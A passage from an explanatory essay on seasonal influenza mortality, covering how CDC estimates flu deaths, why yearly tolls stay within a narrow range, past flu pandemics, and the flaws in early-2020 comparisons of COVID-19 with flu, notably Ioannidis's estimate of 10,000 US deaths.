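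These choices make the dollar estimates look more consistent than they are. Fan's $500 billion and Glennerster's $712 billion seem close, but Fan and colleagues expect three times as many deaths and value each death about half as much. If each death is valued at $1.3 million, with no adjustment for future growth, the expected yearly cost of deaths alone would be about $310 billion on Glennerster's figures, $940 billion on Fan's and $3.3 trillion on Madhav's.

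## Why seasonal flu deaths vary within a narrow range

In the United States, the worst flu season since 2010 killed only about eight times as many people as the mildest. Influenza spreads from person to person, so its yearly death toll could in principle vary as widely as that of any other epidemic disease. It stays within a narrow range mainly because most people already have some immunity to the strains that circulate each winter.

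### Immunity from earlier winters

After an infection or a vaccination, the immune system can recognize the proteins on the surface of the virus. This protection is partial, and it fades. Small mutations also build up in the surface proteins, a process called antigenic drift, so people slowly become susceptible again. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks these changes. Its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for mid-November divides a newly named branch of the H1N1 virus into four sub-branches with different mutations. Even so, nearly all the viruses CDC had tested since May still closely resembled the strains in the vaccine.

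Partial immunity greatly reduces how far a virus can spread. Suppose a flu virus has an R0 of 2, but 35 percent of people are immune when winter begins. Each case then infects 1.3 others on average, which is close to the usual estimates for seasonal flu. According to the final-size equation, the virus infects 42 percent of the susceptible people, or 27 percent of the population. If nobody were immune, it would infect 80 percent.

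Each flu season changes how many people are immune when the next one starts, which limits the wide variation that being so close to the threshold of 1 could otherwise cause. Suppose that drift, fading immunity and births together raise the reproduction number by 0.55 between one winter and the next. A season that starts at 1.3 leaves enough people immune to lower the number to 0.75, so the next season starts at 1.3 again. If one winter starts at 1.1, flu infects only 18 percent of susceptible people, and the following winter starts at 1.46. That larger season leaves more people immune, and later winters start at 1.20, 1.37 and 1.25, moving back towards 1.3. Real seasons are less orderly because several strains compete and drift is faster in some years than others.

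The season is also short. WHO's *Influenza (seasonal)* (2025) reports that epidemics in temperate climates occur mainly in winter, while in the tropics flu can circulate all year and cause outbreaks less regularly. In temperate countries, spring usually ends an epidemic that might otherwise continue.

Because flu's reproduction number is low, modest precautions can stop it. Preventing 23 percent of transmission is enough to lower the reproduction number from 1.3 to 1, compared with 60 percent for a virus with a reproduction number of 2.5. Flu was so rare in 2020–21, when people were avoiding COVID-19, that CDC published no estimate of deaths. The 2021–22 season was the mildest for which CDC has published an estimate, and its *Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2021-2022 Flu Season* suggests that COVID-19 precautions may have affected that season too.

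Vaccination reduces deaths further. CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* estimates that vaccines prevented about 12,000 deaths in a season when 45,000 people died, a reduction of about a fifth. People aged 65 and over, 63 percent of whom were vaccinated, accounted for 81 percent of the deaths prevented, even though the vaccine was only 44 percent effective at keeping them out of hospital.

### Fifteen American seasons

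The table combines figures from CDC's *Past Seasons Estimated Influenza Disease Burden* with more recent ones, including those in CDC's *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2023–2024 Flu Season*. The 2025–26 figure comes from *Ask the Experts*, a reference page from the vaccination organization Immunize.org, and an early range for 2024–25 comes from *Influenza*, an older page from the same organization.

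| Season | Estimated US deaths | 95 percent uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 36,000 | 21,000 to 140,000 |
| 2011–12 | 12,000 | 10,000 to 23,000 |
| 2012–13 | 42,000 | 25,000 to 110,000 |
| 2013–14 | 37,000 | 23,000 to 100,000 |
| 2014–15 | 51,000 | 34,000 to 100,000 |
| 2015–16 | 22,000 | 17,000 to 35,000 |
| 2016–17 | 38,000 | 28,000 to 60,000 |
| 2017–18 | 51,000 | 36,000 to 95,000 |
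| 2018–19 | 27,000 | 19,000 to 96,000 |
| 2019–20 | 25,000 | 18,000 to 78,000 |
| 2021–22 | 6,300 | 4,100 to 14,000 |
| 2022–23 (preliminary) | 21,000 | 18,000 to 97,000 |
| 2023–24 (preliminary) | 28,000 | 22,000 to 54,000 |
| 2024–25 (preliminary) | 45,000 | 27,000 to 130,000 (early range) |
| 2025–26 (preliminary) | at least 24,000 | – |

Flu killed 8.1 times as many people in the worst seasons as in the mildest. CDC's *Facts About Estimated Flu Burden* gives a maximum of 52,000 deaths, which raises the ratio to 8.3. Without 2021–22, when COVID-19 precautions may have reduced flu, the ratio falls to about 4.

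The 15 seasons average about 31,000 deaths, with a median of 28,000, so a typical season is a good guide to the average. The deadliest season accounts for 11 percent of the deaths. Even under an exponential distribution, the largest of 15 tolls would typically account for about 22 percent.

The range of seasonal flu deaths is narrow only compared with that of epidemics in general. If flu deaths were independent of one another, like deaths from falls, chance would typically move a season's total of 31,000 by about 180 either way. The actual standard deviation is about 13,000, and CDC says the burden of flu "can vary widely from season to season".

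Flu deaths vary partly with which strain is most common. Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics*, found that older people die at higher rates in seasons dominated by H3N2, one of the two type A subtypes now in circulation. More cases therefore don't always mean more deaths. In 2024–25 an estimated 51 million Americans fell ill, the most since 2010, but fewer died than in 2017–18, when 41 million fell ill. CDC's figures work out to between 0.06 and 0.17 deaths per 100 illnesses, depending on the season.

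Paget and colleagues estimated worldwide flu deaths for each year from 2002 to 2011, leaving out the pandemic year of 2009. Their estimates averaged 389,000 and ranged from 294,000 in 2002 to 518,000 in 2004, so the highest was only 1.8 times the lowest. WHO's worldwide range of 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year doesn't show how individual years differed. A worldwide total can be steadier than a regional one because a bad season in one region may coincide with a mild one elsewhere. In the Americas alone, the toll ranged from 27,000 to 89,000.

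The worldwide average is much less certain than these figures make it look. Paget's group had data from 31 countries with 37 percent of the world's population, and extrapolated to the rest. Only one, South Africa, was in sub-Saharan Africa. The estimate also changes more with the method than with the year. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, an earlier study from the same project, put an average season at 210,000 deaths. *Mortality, morbidity, and hospitalisations due to influenza lower respiratory tract infections, 2017* estimated 145,000 for that year, partly because it counted only deaths from lower respiratory infections that flu had directly caused.

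### How CDC estimates flu deaths

Most people who die of flu never have a positive test. Many are old and already have heart or lung disease, and by the time they reach a hospital the virus may no longer be detectable. Their death certificates often list pneumonia or heart failure instead. CDC therefore starts from hospital patients with confirmed flu and works out the deaths in three steps. The figures for 2017–18 show how large the adjustments are:

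1. A network of hospitals that serve roughly a tenth of the US population reports its confirmed flu patients. *Cumulative laboratory-confirmed influenza-associated hospitalization rates, overall and by age group* gives a rate of 102.9 per 100,000 people for that season. In a country of about 326 million, that would be 335,000 patients.
2. CDC raises the rate to allow for patients whom nobody tested and for tests that missed the virus, then applies it to the whole population by age group. The estimate for 2017–18 was 710,000 hospital patients.
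3. CDC multiplies hospital patients by a ratio of deaths to hospitalizations, which includes an allowance for people who die elsewhere. It derives that allowance from death certificates. The result was 51,000 deaths, or about 7 for every 100 hospital patients.

CDC's adjustment for missed infections roughly doubled the number of hospital patients in 2017–18. In 2011–12 it raised the number almost fivefold, from about 27,000 nationwide (based on the confirmed rate of 8.7 per 100,000) to an estimated 130,000. The confirmed rates for these two seasons differ by a factor of 12, but the estimates differ by a factor of 5.5. So the narrow range depends partly on whether CDC correctly judged how many infections doctors missed each year.

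Data on testing and death certificates can take two years to arrive, and until then CDC estimates flu deaths using figures from earlier seasons. Its estimate for 2021–22 rose from 4,900 to 6,300 deaths when the missing data came in. The 2024–25 estimate will stay preliminary until about 2027.

CDC also counts every death to which flu probably contributed, even if it wasn't the primary cause. That is a reasonable way to measure flu's burden, but it differs from counting people who died with a positive test.

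### Counted deaths and estimated deaths

This difference mattered in the spring of 2020, when public officials compared COVID-19 with a bad flu season. About 65,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early May, which looked similar to CDC's figures for flu. The American physicians Faust and del Rio (2020) objected in *Assessment of Deaths From COVID-19 and From Seasonal Influenza* that health authorities had counted the COVID-19 deaths but estimated the flu deaths. For the 2013–14 to 2018–19 seasons, the estimates at the time ranged from 23,000 to 61,000 flu deaths a season, while the counts ranged from 3,448 to 15,620. On average, the estimates were nearly six times the counts.

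Faust and del Rio compared counted COVID-19 deaths with counted flu deaths rather than with CDC's flu estimates. The United States reported 15,455 COVID-19 deaths in the week ending 21 April 2020. In the worst week of each flu season from 2013–14 to 2019–20, it counted between 351 and 1,626 flu deaths, with an average of 752. The COVID-19 week had 9.5 to 44 times as many deaths as these peak flu weeks, and about 20 times their average. Comparing the 60,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of April with the flu estimates would have given a ratio of only 1.0 to 2.6. Faust and del Rio concluded that CDC overstates flu deaths, the COVID-19 count was too low, or both.

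Their comparison was a clear improvement, but a ratio of 20 probably exaggerates the difference. Doctors had to report COVID-19 deaths but not adult flu deaths, so the flu count misses a larger share. Excess deaths avoid this problem. *Excess Deaths during Influenza and Coronavirus Disease and Infection-Fatality Rate* used them to compare the two diseases in the Netherlands. The first COVID-19 wave caused 9,554 excess deaths, about as many as the 9,373 in the severe flu epidemic of 2017–18, but it did so in only eight weeks and despite control measures. Deaths from all causes were 41 percent above the expected number during the COVID-19 wave, compared with 18 percent during the flu epidemic.

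Excess deaths in the Dutch wave were 1.8 times the confirmed COVID-19 deaths. If the American count was too low by the same factor, and if CDC is right that true flu deaths are about six times the counted ones, the ratio of COVID-19 deaths to flu deaths falls from 20 to about 6. Even this rough estimate would make COVID-19 far more dangerous than flu, and it comes from a period when much of the country was staying at home.

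*Comparing COVID-19 Deaths to Flu Deaths Is like Comparing Apples to Oranges*, a Scientific American article with the same argument, called CDC's flu death figures "wildly inflated statistical estimates", but the Dutch data give no sign that they are several times too high. Flu epidemics in the Netherlands averaged about 4,000 excess deaths in a population of about 17 million, which would correspond to more than 75,000 in the United States. Cold weather and other winter viruses cause some of those deaths, and the two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

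### Strains that escape existing immunity

Most people's immune systems can partly recognize the strains discussed so far, but influenza A viruses can also change abruptly. Their subtypes are named after two surface proteins, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N). When a human flu virus and an animal one infect the same cell, they can exchange genes and produce a virus with a surface protein that few living people have encountered. Virologists call this antigenic shift. A bird or pig virus can also adapt to humans without such an exchange.

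Existing antibodies give little protection against the new protein, so almost everyone is susceptible. In the earlier example, that raises the share infected from 27 to 80 percent. People without prior immunity may also become more seriously ill, so deaths can rise by a much larger factor than infections.

This happened in 1957, when an H2N2 virus replaced the circulating H1N1 strains, and again in 1968, when H3N2 replaced H2N2. The 1968 virus kept the older N2 protein, which may have left people with some protection. The H1N1 virus of 1918 was also new to most people, though its exact origin is still disputed. *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City* (Faust, Lin and del Rio, 2020) gives the usual estimate for 1918, about 50 million deaths worldwide, including 675,000 in the United States. The last column of the table divides each pandemic's usual estimate by the 389,000 deaths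 that Paget and colleagues found in an average year of seasonal flu.

| Pandemic | Usual estimate of deaths | Range of estimates | Equivalent in years of seasonal flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 (H1N1) | 50 million | 17 million to 100 million | About 130 |
| 1957 (H2N2) | 1.1 million | Under 1 million to 4 million | About 3 |
| 1968 (H3N2) | 1 million | Under 1 million to 4 million | About 3 |

At today's average, seasonal flu would kill about 39 million people in a century, fewer than the usual estimate for the 1918 pandemic alone. The lowest estimate for 1918 is below that total, but it still equals 44 years of seasonal flu deaths.

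The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were much closer in size to ordinary seasons, although the world then had less than half its present population. A new surface protein removes the immunity that normally limits deaths, but these pandemics show that it doesn't always lead to catastrophe. The death toll also depends on how easily the strain spreads and how often it kills. The 1918 strain killed nearly 3 percent of humanity, about 470 times the share that dies of flu in an average modern year. Wider spread can explain only a small part of that difference, so infections in 1918 must also have been far deadlier. Many victims died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could not yet treat with antibiotics.

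Flu causes both a fairly stable yearly burden and pandemics, and pandemic viruses can become seasonal as people acquire immunity. Today's H3N2 strains descend from the virus that caused the 1968 pandemic, and today's H1N1 strains descend from the one that caused the much milder 2009 pandemic. A strain that most people have never encountered, such as a version of the H5N1 bird flu that could spread easily between humans, would begin without that immunity to limit it.

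### What 15 seasons can and cannot rule out

Even for familiar strains, 15 seasons are too few to prove that the tail is thin. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the US estimates would give a season with more than 100,000 deaths a probability of roughly one in ten million. A lognormal distribution matched to the mean and standard deviation of the estimates' logarithms would give it a probability of about one in 90. Both distributions are broadly compatible with the 15 estimates. The uncertainty intervals for several of those seasons also reach 100,000 deaths or more.

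The records also leave out the years that would widen the range most. CDC's series starts in 2010–11, just after the most recent pandemic, and Paget and colleagues excluded 2009 to study seasonal flu. Leaving out pandemics is sensible for measuring an ordinary winter, but it means that neither record can be used to estimate how often pandemics occur. There were four flu pandemics in the 108 years from 1918 to 2025. If they occur at random at that rate, any 15 consecutive years have about a 57 percent chance of containing none.

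## Where comparing a new pathogen with seasonal flu goes wrong

Seasonal flu is a natural comparison for a new disease because it kills a fairly steady number of people each year and nearly everyone has heard of it. In early 2020, several well-known writers used it to argue that people were overreacting to the new coronavirus. They made several mistakes, the most serious of which was assuming that few people would catch the virus.

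### The comparisons of early 2020

The earliest columns explained the public's fear as a mental habit. On 1 February, the Anchorage Daily News (2020) ran one blaming the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. According to the column, people worried too much about the new virus because they remembered Ebola and Zika. An article that The Conversation published on 4 February, reprinted as ScienceBlogs' *Coronavirus* (2020), had the advice "Worry About The Flu Instead" in its headline. It argued that evolution has primed people to fear sudden infections, much as it has primed them to fear snakes. It also compared the virus with SARS, which had infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. An essay in The New York Times made a similar argument about fear when the United States had 12 confirmed cases.

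In a column for Bloomberg Opinion, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supported the argument with experimental evidence. He described "probability neglect", in which people who are frightened of an outcome give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein acknowledged that nobody could yet say how large the threat from the coronavirus was, but he thought many people were more scared than they had reason to be.

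On 2 March, the vaccine expert Paul Offit said he couldn't imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage that flu does in the United States every year. Ten days later, in *Why what does not kill us makes us panic*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blamed the panic on people's fear of "dread risks", events that kill many people within a short time. He wrote that plane crashes and epidemics frighten people easily, while car accidents and seasonal flu kill as many or more over a longer period and frighten hardly anyone.

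The most detailed comparison came on 17 March, when the virus had killed 68 Americans. In *A fiasco in the making?*, an essay for the medical news site STAT, Ioannidis (2020) warned that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. He calculated that the virus might kill about 10,000 Americans, few enough to go unnoticed among deaths from flu-like illness.

### The case for the comparison

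These writers had good reason for doubt, given past alarms. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom from the 2009 swine flu, and 457 people died. Predictions of British deaths from the human form of mad cow disease ran from 50 to 150,000, and the actual toll was near the low end. Most new outbreaks stay small, so someone who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be right, but would miss the few outbreaks that cause most of the deaths.

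Fear of a threat can also cause deaths. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because they drove instead of flying. In 2020, according to Ioannidis and colleagues, patients with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals and doctors postponed cancer treatment. New York sent COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because it expected its hospitals to fill up. *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* also lists lost schooling, poverty and public debt among the harms of the response, although it accepts that early precautions may have been justified.

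Flu was also a neglected problem, as Gigerenzer and Ioannidis both argued. Vaccinating more people against it would have saved lives however severe the coronavirus turned out to be.

But the psychological argument is weaker than it looks. Hsee and Rottenstreich told their subjects the probability of a shock, so they could tell when people ignored it. In February 2020 nobody knew the probability of a severe pandemic, so a psychologist could not show that people were too afraid, only that frightened people reason badly about probabilities. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argues that Sunstein had no justification for applying probability neglect to COVID-19.

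*Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change* (2021) uses the availability heuristic to explain why Americans worried too little, rather than too much. Few of them had experienced severe illness from SARS or swine flu, so they had no frightening memory to draw on. Because the heuristic can explain both too much fear and too little, it can't be used to determine which one a population has.

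Some of the supporting figures were also wrong. Gigerenzer wrote that seasonal flu killed orders of magnitude more people than swine flu in 2009. That can't be true worldwide, because he also estimated that swine flu killed hundreds of thousands of people, which is about what seasonal flu kills in a year.

Several of the writers soon changed their minds. By 26 March, Sunstein (2020) was explaining in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* why the pandemic made his usual cost-benefit analysis especially difficult. Gigerenzer called COVID-19 "a serious threat" in a later interview with BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, though he still thought fear of sudden mass deaths was playing a part. Offit joked that he had been wrong in front of millions of people.

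### Deaths so far and deaths in a full year

Flu's annual death toll is a final count, whereas the early count for COVID-19 was still rising. The 68 American deaths by 16 March looked small beside the 31,000 in an average flu season. But New York's governor soon reported that infections there were doubling nearly every three days. If deaths across the country had grown at that rate, they would have passed 31,000 in just under four weeks. The actual count reached about 60,000 by the end of April, an average of one doubling every 4.6 days.

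Deaths also lag behind infections, so the number of deaths so far is a poor guide to the number that can no longer be prevented. Suppose that people who die of a disease do so three weeks after infection, and that infections double every three days. Infections have then doubled seven times since the people now dying were infected, so 68 deaths to date imply about 8,700 deaths (68 × 2^7) among everyone infected so far. With a doubling time of 4.6 days, the figure is about 1,600.

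Ioannidis did consider growth. He asked whether 68 deaths would really become 680, 6,800, 68,000 and 680,000, and how anyone could tell where the growth would stop. This was a fair question, since no epidemic grows exponentially for ever. But growth slows when people become immune or change their behaviour, and in mid-March neither had happened on a large scale in the United States, where deaths eventually passed 680,000.

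The comparison with SARS had a related flaw. SARS killed only 774 people because health authorities contained it, not because it was mild. It killed about 10 percent of patients, and the ScienceBlogs article suggested that the new virus might kill a similar share. A virus that deadly would kill far more people than flu if it spread as widely.

### Different ways of counting deaths and cases

Faust and del Rio showed that comparing counted COVID-19 deaths with estimated flu deaths made the new disease look milder than it was. Ioannidis knew how much flu testing misses. He noted that American laboratories had confirmed 222,552 flu infections that season, while CDC estimated 36 to 51 million flu-like illnesses, so tests had confirmed roughly one illness in 200. His figure of 10,000 COVID-19 deaths avoided the mismatch between counts and estimates because he derived it from assumed infections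 rather than positive tests.

He went too far in saying that 10,000 extra deaths would disappear in the noise. CDC's estimated range for that flu season, 22,000 to 55,000 deaths, is wide because the total is hard to measure. But deaths concentrated in a few weeks and places are much easier to see, as the Dutch excess deaths in the first COVID-19 wave showed.

Confusing the case fatality rate with the infection fatality rate distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. In March 2020, WHO reported that 3.4 percent of people with confirmed COVID-19 had died. Flu kills about 0.1 percent of the people it makes ill, so the new disease looked 34 times as deadly. Ioannidis rightly objected that doctors were mostly testing the sickest patients, so confirmed cases left out most infections.

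His correction introduced a smaller mismatch. He described a COVID-19 fatality rate of 0.05 percent as lower than seasonal flu's, but his rate counted infections without symptoms, while the usual flu rate is deaths per illness. If half of all flu infections cause no symptoms, flu's death rate per infection is half its rate per illness, or about 0.05 percent.

Fatality rates can also rise as an outbreak goes on. Ioannidis used the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which nearly everyone had been tested, and counted seven deaths among 700 infected people. *The Corona Princess* (2020) reports nine deaths among 712 by 19 March. Ioannidis had widened his range to allow for further deaths.

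### One person's risk and a population's

In a Bloomberg column, Sunstein recommended calming the residents of a city with a few cases by telling them that their risk of infection was much lower than their risk of catching flu. Suppose the city has 500,000 people, and five are infectious and infect an average of 2.5 others each. A resident's chance of being among the next people infected is about 1 in 40,000, so the reassurance is true for a resident asking about this week. But a mayor asking about this year needs a very different answer, because if nobody changes their behaviour, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 eventually infects 89 percent of the city. With an infection fatality rate of 0.3 percent, about 1,300 residents die.

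Even a correct estimate of one person's risk over the whole epidemic can mislead a government. Before vaccines, a 30-year-old who caught COVID-19 had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of dying from it, which many people would accept without much thought. If everyone in a country of 330 million faced that risk, an epidemic that infected 60 percent of them would kill about 113,000 people.

Gigerenzer's contrast between sudden and gradual deaths has a similar problem. Deaths in an epidemic can multiply, unlike deaths on the road, and the surge of patients can overwhelm hospitals. Ioannidis himself wrote that if this happened, most of the extra deaths might come from untreated heart attacks, strokes and injuries. Gigerenzer was right that people tend to overlook steady losses, and a death in an epidemic is no worse than a death on the road, but some of the public's greater fear of epidemics reflects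 a real difference between the risks.

### How the assumption of 1 percent infected produced 10,000 deaths

Ioannidis multiplied the US population by an attack rate of 1 percent and an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 0.3 percent:

330,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 9,900 deaths.

He based the 0.3 percent on the Diamond Princess, where 1.0 percent of infected people had died. The passengers were mostly elderly, so he adjusted for the ages of the American population, which gave 0.125 percent. Because there had been only seven deaths, he thought the true rate could be five times lower or higher. After also allowing for later deaths and for differences in health between the passengers and the general population, he settled on a range of 0.05 to 1 percent, with 0.3 percent as a "mid-range guess".

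The essay gave no such derivation for the 1 percent attack rate. The table shows what happens when it varies too.

| Share of Americans infected | IFR of 0.05% | IFR of 0.3% | IFR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,650 deaths | 9,900 | 33,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 | 198,000 | 660,000 |
| 60% | 99,000 | 594,000 | 1.98 million |

COVID-19 looked smaller than flu mainly because the assumed attack rate was low. Raising the IFR from 0.3 to 1 percent multiplies the deaths by about three, while raising the attack rate from 1 to 60 percent multiplies them by 60. With 1 percent of people infected, even the highest IFR in his range gives only about as many deaths as an average flu season. With 60 percent infected, even the lowest IFR, which he considered lower than flu's, gives about three times as many deaths as an average flu season.

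There were several reasons to doubt it at the time. Ioannidis himself cited 36 to 51 million flu-like illnesses that season, equal to 11 to 15 percent of Americans, even though many already had some immunity to flu. If the new virus had infected only that many people, his infection fatality rate of 0.3 percent would have meant 108,000 to 153,000 deaths. On the Diamond Princess, the ship from which he took his fatality rate, 19 percent of the people on board had tested positive despite a quarantine. The researcher Hilda Bastian and readers of STAT made the same objection soon after the essay appeared, according to an article by the neurologist Jonathan Howard in Science-Based Medicine.

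A 1 percent attack rate would be unusual. By the final-size equation, if nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions, an epidemic stops at 1 percent only if R0 is about 1.005, while an R0 of about 1.5 gives an attack rate of 60 percent. A virus with a higher R0 could still infect only 1 percent of a country if people contained it, but the small toll would then result from their precautions and could hardly show that those precautions were unnecessary.

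### A single estimate or a range

Anyone who used the 10,000 deaths as a best guess would have missed most of the expected toll. Suppose that a planner in March 2020 gave a 98 percent chance to the 9,900 deaths and a 2 percent chance to the 594,000 in the bottom row. The likely outcome adds about 9,700 to the expected number of deaths, and the unlikely one adds about 11,900. If all nine cells in the table were equally likely, the average would be about 401,000 deaths, and more than half of it would come from the single worst cell. Equal weights are arbitrary, but any weights that give the bottom row more than a negligible chance put the average far above 10,000.

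McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected ranges of this kind in five surveys from 16 March to 4 May 2020. They asked specialists in disease modelling how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would report by the end of the year, then averaged the probabilities that each expert's answers implied. The central estimates ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, or four to seven times the average annual toll of flu, while the reported total was 336,802.

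The central estimates were too low, but all five ranges included the actual number. On 16 March, the day before Ioannidis's essay, the combined range started at 6,000 deaths, so the experts also considered about 10,000 deaths possible, but they put the chance of more than 250,000 at 45 percent. A health official who saw only the central estimate would have missed how likely a much worse outcome was.

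Experts are not always this good at expressing their uncertainty. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts predicted more accurately than the public but still substantially underestimated the pandemic.

### Was it a forecast?

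Ioannidis denies that he predicted 10,000 deaths. In their reply, he, Cripps and Tanner say the essay's message was that nobody knew how many people would die. It presented two extreme scenarios, 10,000 deaths in the United States and 40 million deaths, to show how much depended on getting better data. They add that the essay began by accepting that the pandemic was a serious threat. In interviews that March, Ioannidis also supported strict measures for the time being.

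Much of this is fair. The essay never claimed that the death toll was known, and it repeatedly called for testing random samples of the population, which would have been extremely useful. Critics who quote the 10,000 figure as a plain prediction leave out both points.

But Ioannidis did not treat the two scenarios equally in the essay. He calculated the low toll from a "mid-range guess" at the IFR and wrote that such an outbreak would get less media coverage than a dull basketball game. He called the high toll the most pessimistic scenario, "which I do not espouse". Howard also quotes a paper Ioannidis published two days later, which described the claim that 20 to 60 percent of adults would catch the virus as "substantially exaggerated". The essay is best read as an argument for uncertainty by someone who thought the low end much more likely. The reply also compares an American toll of 10,000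 with a worldwide one. The pessimistic scenario implies about 2 million deaths in the United States.

In April, Ioannidis estimated that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. The death count passed that number within weeks. He later called the estimate foolish, and blamed a broad official definition of COVID-19 deaths, delays in reporting, and the failure to protect nursing homes. Howard objects that Ioannidis did not admit in any of these explanations that he had underestimated the virus, and that official counts were more likely to undercount COVID-19 deaths than to overcount them.

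### How deadly COVID-19 turned out to be

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) gives the broadest estimates for the period before vaccines. It combines antibody surveys, which show how many people have been infected, with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths, including unreported ones.

| Age | IFR before vaccines | Approximate chance of death |
|---|---|---|
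| 7 | 0.0023% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 30 | 0.057% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 60 | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 90 | 20% | 1 in 5 |

The risk of death rises so steeply with age that a country's IFR depends heavily on how old its people are. National rates differed by a factor of more than 30, and were over 1.7 percent in Japan and Spain in July 2020. The median across countries fell from 0.47 percent in April 2020 to 0.31 percent at the start of 2021, possibly because treatment had improved.

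Other estimates vary with the places studied. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of 0.27 percent across 51 locations, or 0.23 percent after correcting for the types of antibody each survey measured. Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone estimated 0.68 percent from a different sample. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, put the rate in New York City in the spring of 2020 at 0.06 percent for people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7 percent for those over 75.

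Ioannidis's range of 0.05 to 1 percent therefore held up well for most countries, though 0.3 percent was probably too low for the United States. Howard notes that after two years, COVID-19 had killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The average IFR over that period must have been at least that high, unless Americans had caught the virus more than once on average. Even at the IFR of 0.23 percent from Ioannidis's later study, an epidemic that infected 60 percent of Americans would have killed about 455,000.

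The United States reported 336,802 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, about as many as flu causes in 11 average seasons. By 2023, according to Rickards and Kilpatrick, COVID-19 had killed at least 1.1 million Americans and more than 6.7 million people worldwide. Counts of confirmed deaths miss many victims in countries with little testing. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a WHO estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths the pandemic caused indirectly. Seasonal flu would kill about 780,000 people in two average years.

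The disease took these tolls while people were trying hard to avoid it. Taleb and colleagues complain that anyone who says the virus killed "only" so many people forgets that nearly every affected place took action against it. No one knows what the toll would have been without any action. A well-known model from Imperial College London predicted 2.2 million American deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic and 1.1 to 1.2 million with moderate measures, according to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, which criticizes the model.

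A simpler calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. With an R0 of 2.5 and no response, the virus would have infected 89 percent of Americans and, at the median IFR of April 2020, killed about 1.4 million. The reported toll for 2020 was a quarter of that. Government measures explain only part of the difference, because many people would have stayed at home without being told to. Some deaths were only postponed to 2021 or later, although the delay allowed many people to be vaccinated before they caught the virus. *Unexposed populations and potential COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths in European countries* estimates that the IFR fell across Europe as vaccination spread, earlier in England than in Romania.

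Ioannidis and colleagues doubt that the official measures achieved much. The main historical evidence came from 43 American cities in 1918, where similar measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, while some models for COVID-19 assumed a 25-fold reduction. They also cite a model that predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. That error is good evidence against the model, but it doesn't show how many people would have died if Georgians had gone back to living as they did in 2019.

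In the winter of 2020–21, precautions nearly eliminated flu in the United States, but COVID-19 still killed hundreds of thousands of people. Comparing that winter's COVID-19 deaths with flu deaths in a normal year, without those precautions, therefore understates the difference between the two viruses.

### When the comparison is sound

By the mid-2020s, most people had acquired some immunity to COVID-19 from vaccines or earlier infections, as they had long had to flu. A comparison between the two now makes much more sense, provided that it meets several conditions:

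- It covers the same length of time for both diseases, such as a full year or the 30 days after a positive test.
- It counts deaths in the same way, whether as confirmed deaths, modelled estimates or excess deaths.
- It divides them by the same thing, such as infections, illnesses or hospital patients.
- It compares people of similar age, health and immunity, who are taking similar precautions.
- It considers how many people each disease is likely to infect, as well as how often it kills them, and gives a range if either number is uncertain.

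Immunity made a large difference in the early hospital studies. In South Africa, 17 percent of patients admitted with COVID-19 died, compared with 6 percent of those with flu. *Comparing adults with severe SARS-CoV-2 or influenza infection* attributes the gap to the population's lack of immunity to the new virus and suggests the gap might shrink as immunity spread.

*Trends in Coronavirus Disease 2019 Mortality Within a US Academic Health System* (Turner, Stout and Jenks, 2026) tracks this change at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, comparing about 75,000 positive COVID-19 tests with 25,000 positive influenza A tests. In 2020, 2.2 percent of the COVID-19 patients and 0.3 percent of the flu patients died within 30 days. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the odds of death were 6.1 times as high with COVID-19. By 2025 they were only 1.2 times as high (95 percent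 interval 0.8 to 2.0), so the two diseases may have been equally deadly for the people tested.

Who gets tested can still bias such a result. Turner and colleagues therefore looked separately at patients from 2024 and 2025 who had taken a single test for both viruses. The adjusted odds of death were about the same for both diseases. They could not account for every patient's vaccinations and earlier infections, and they counted deaths from any cause.

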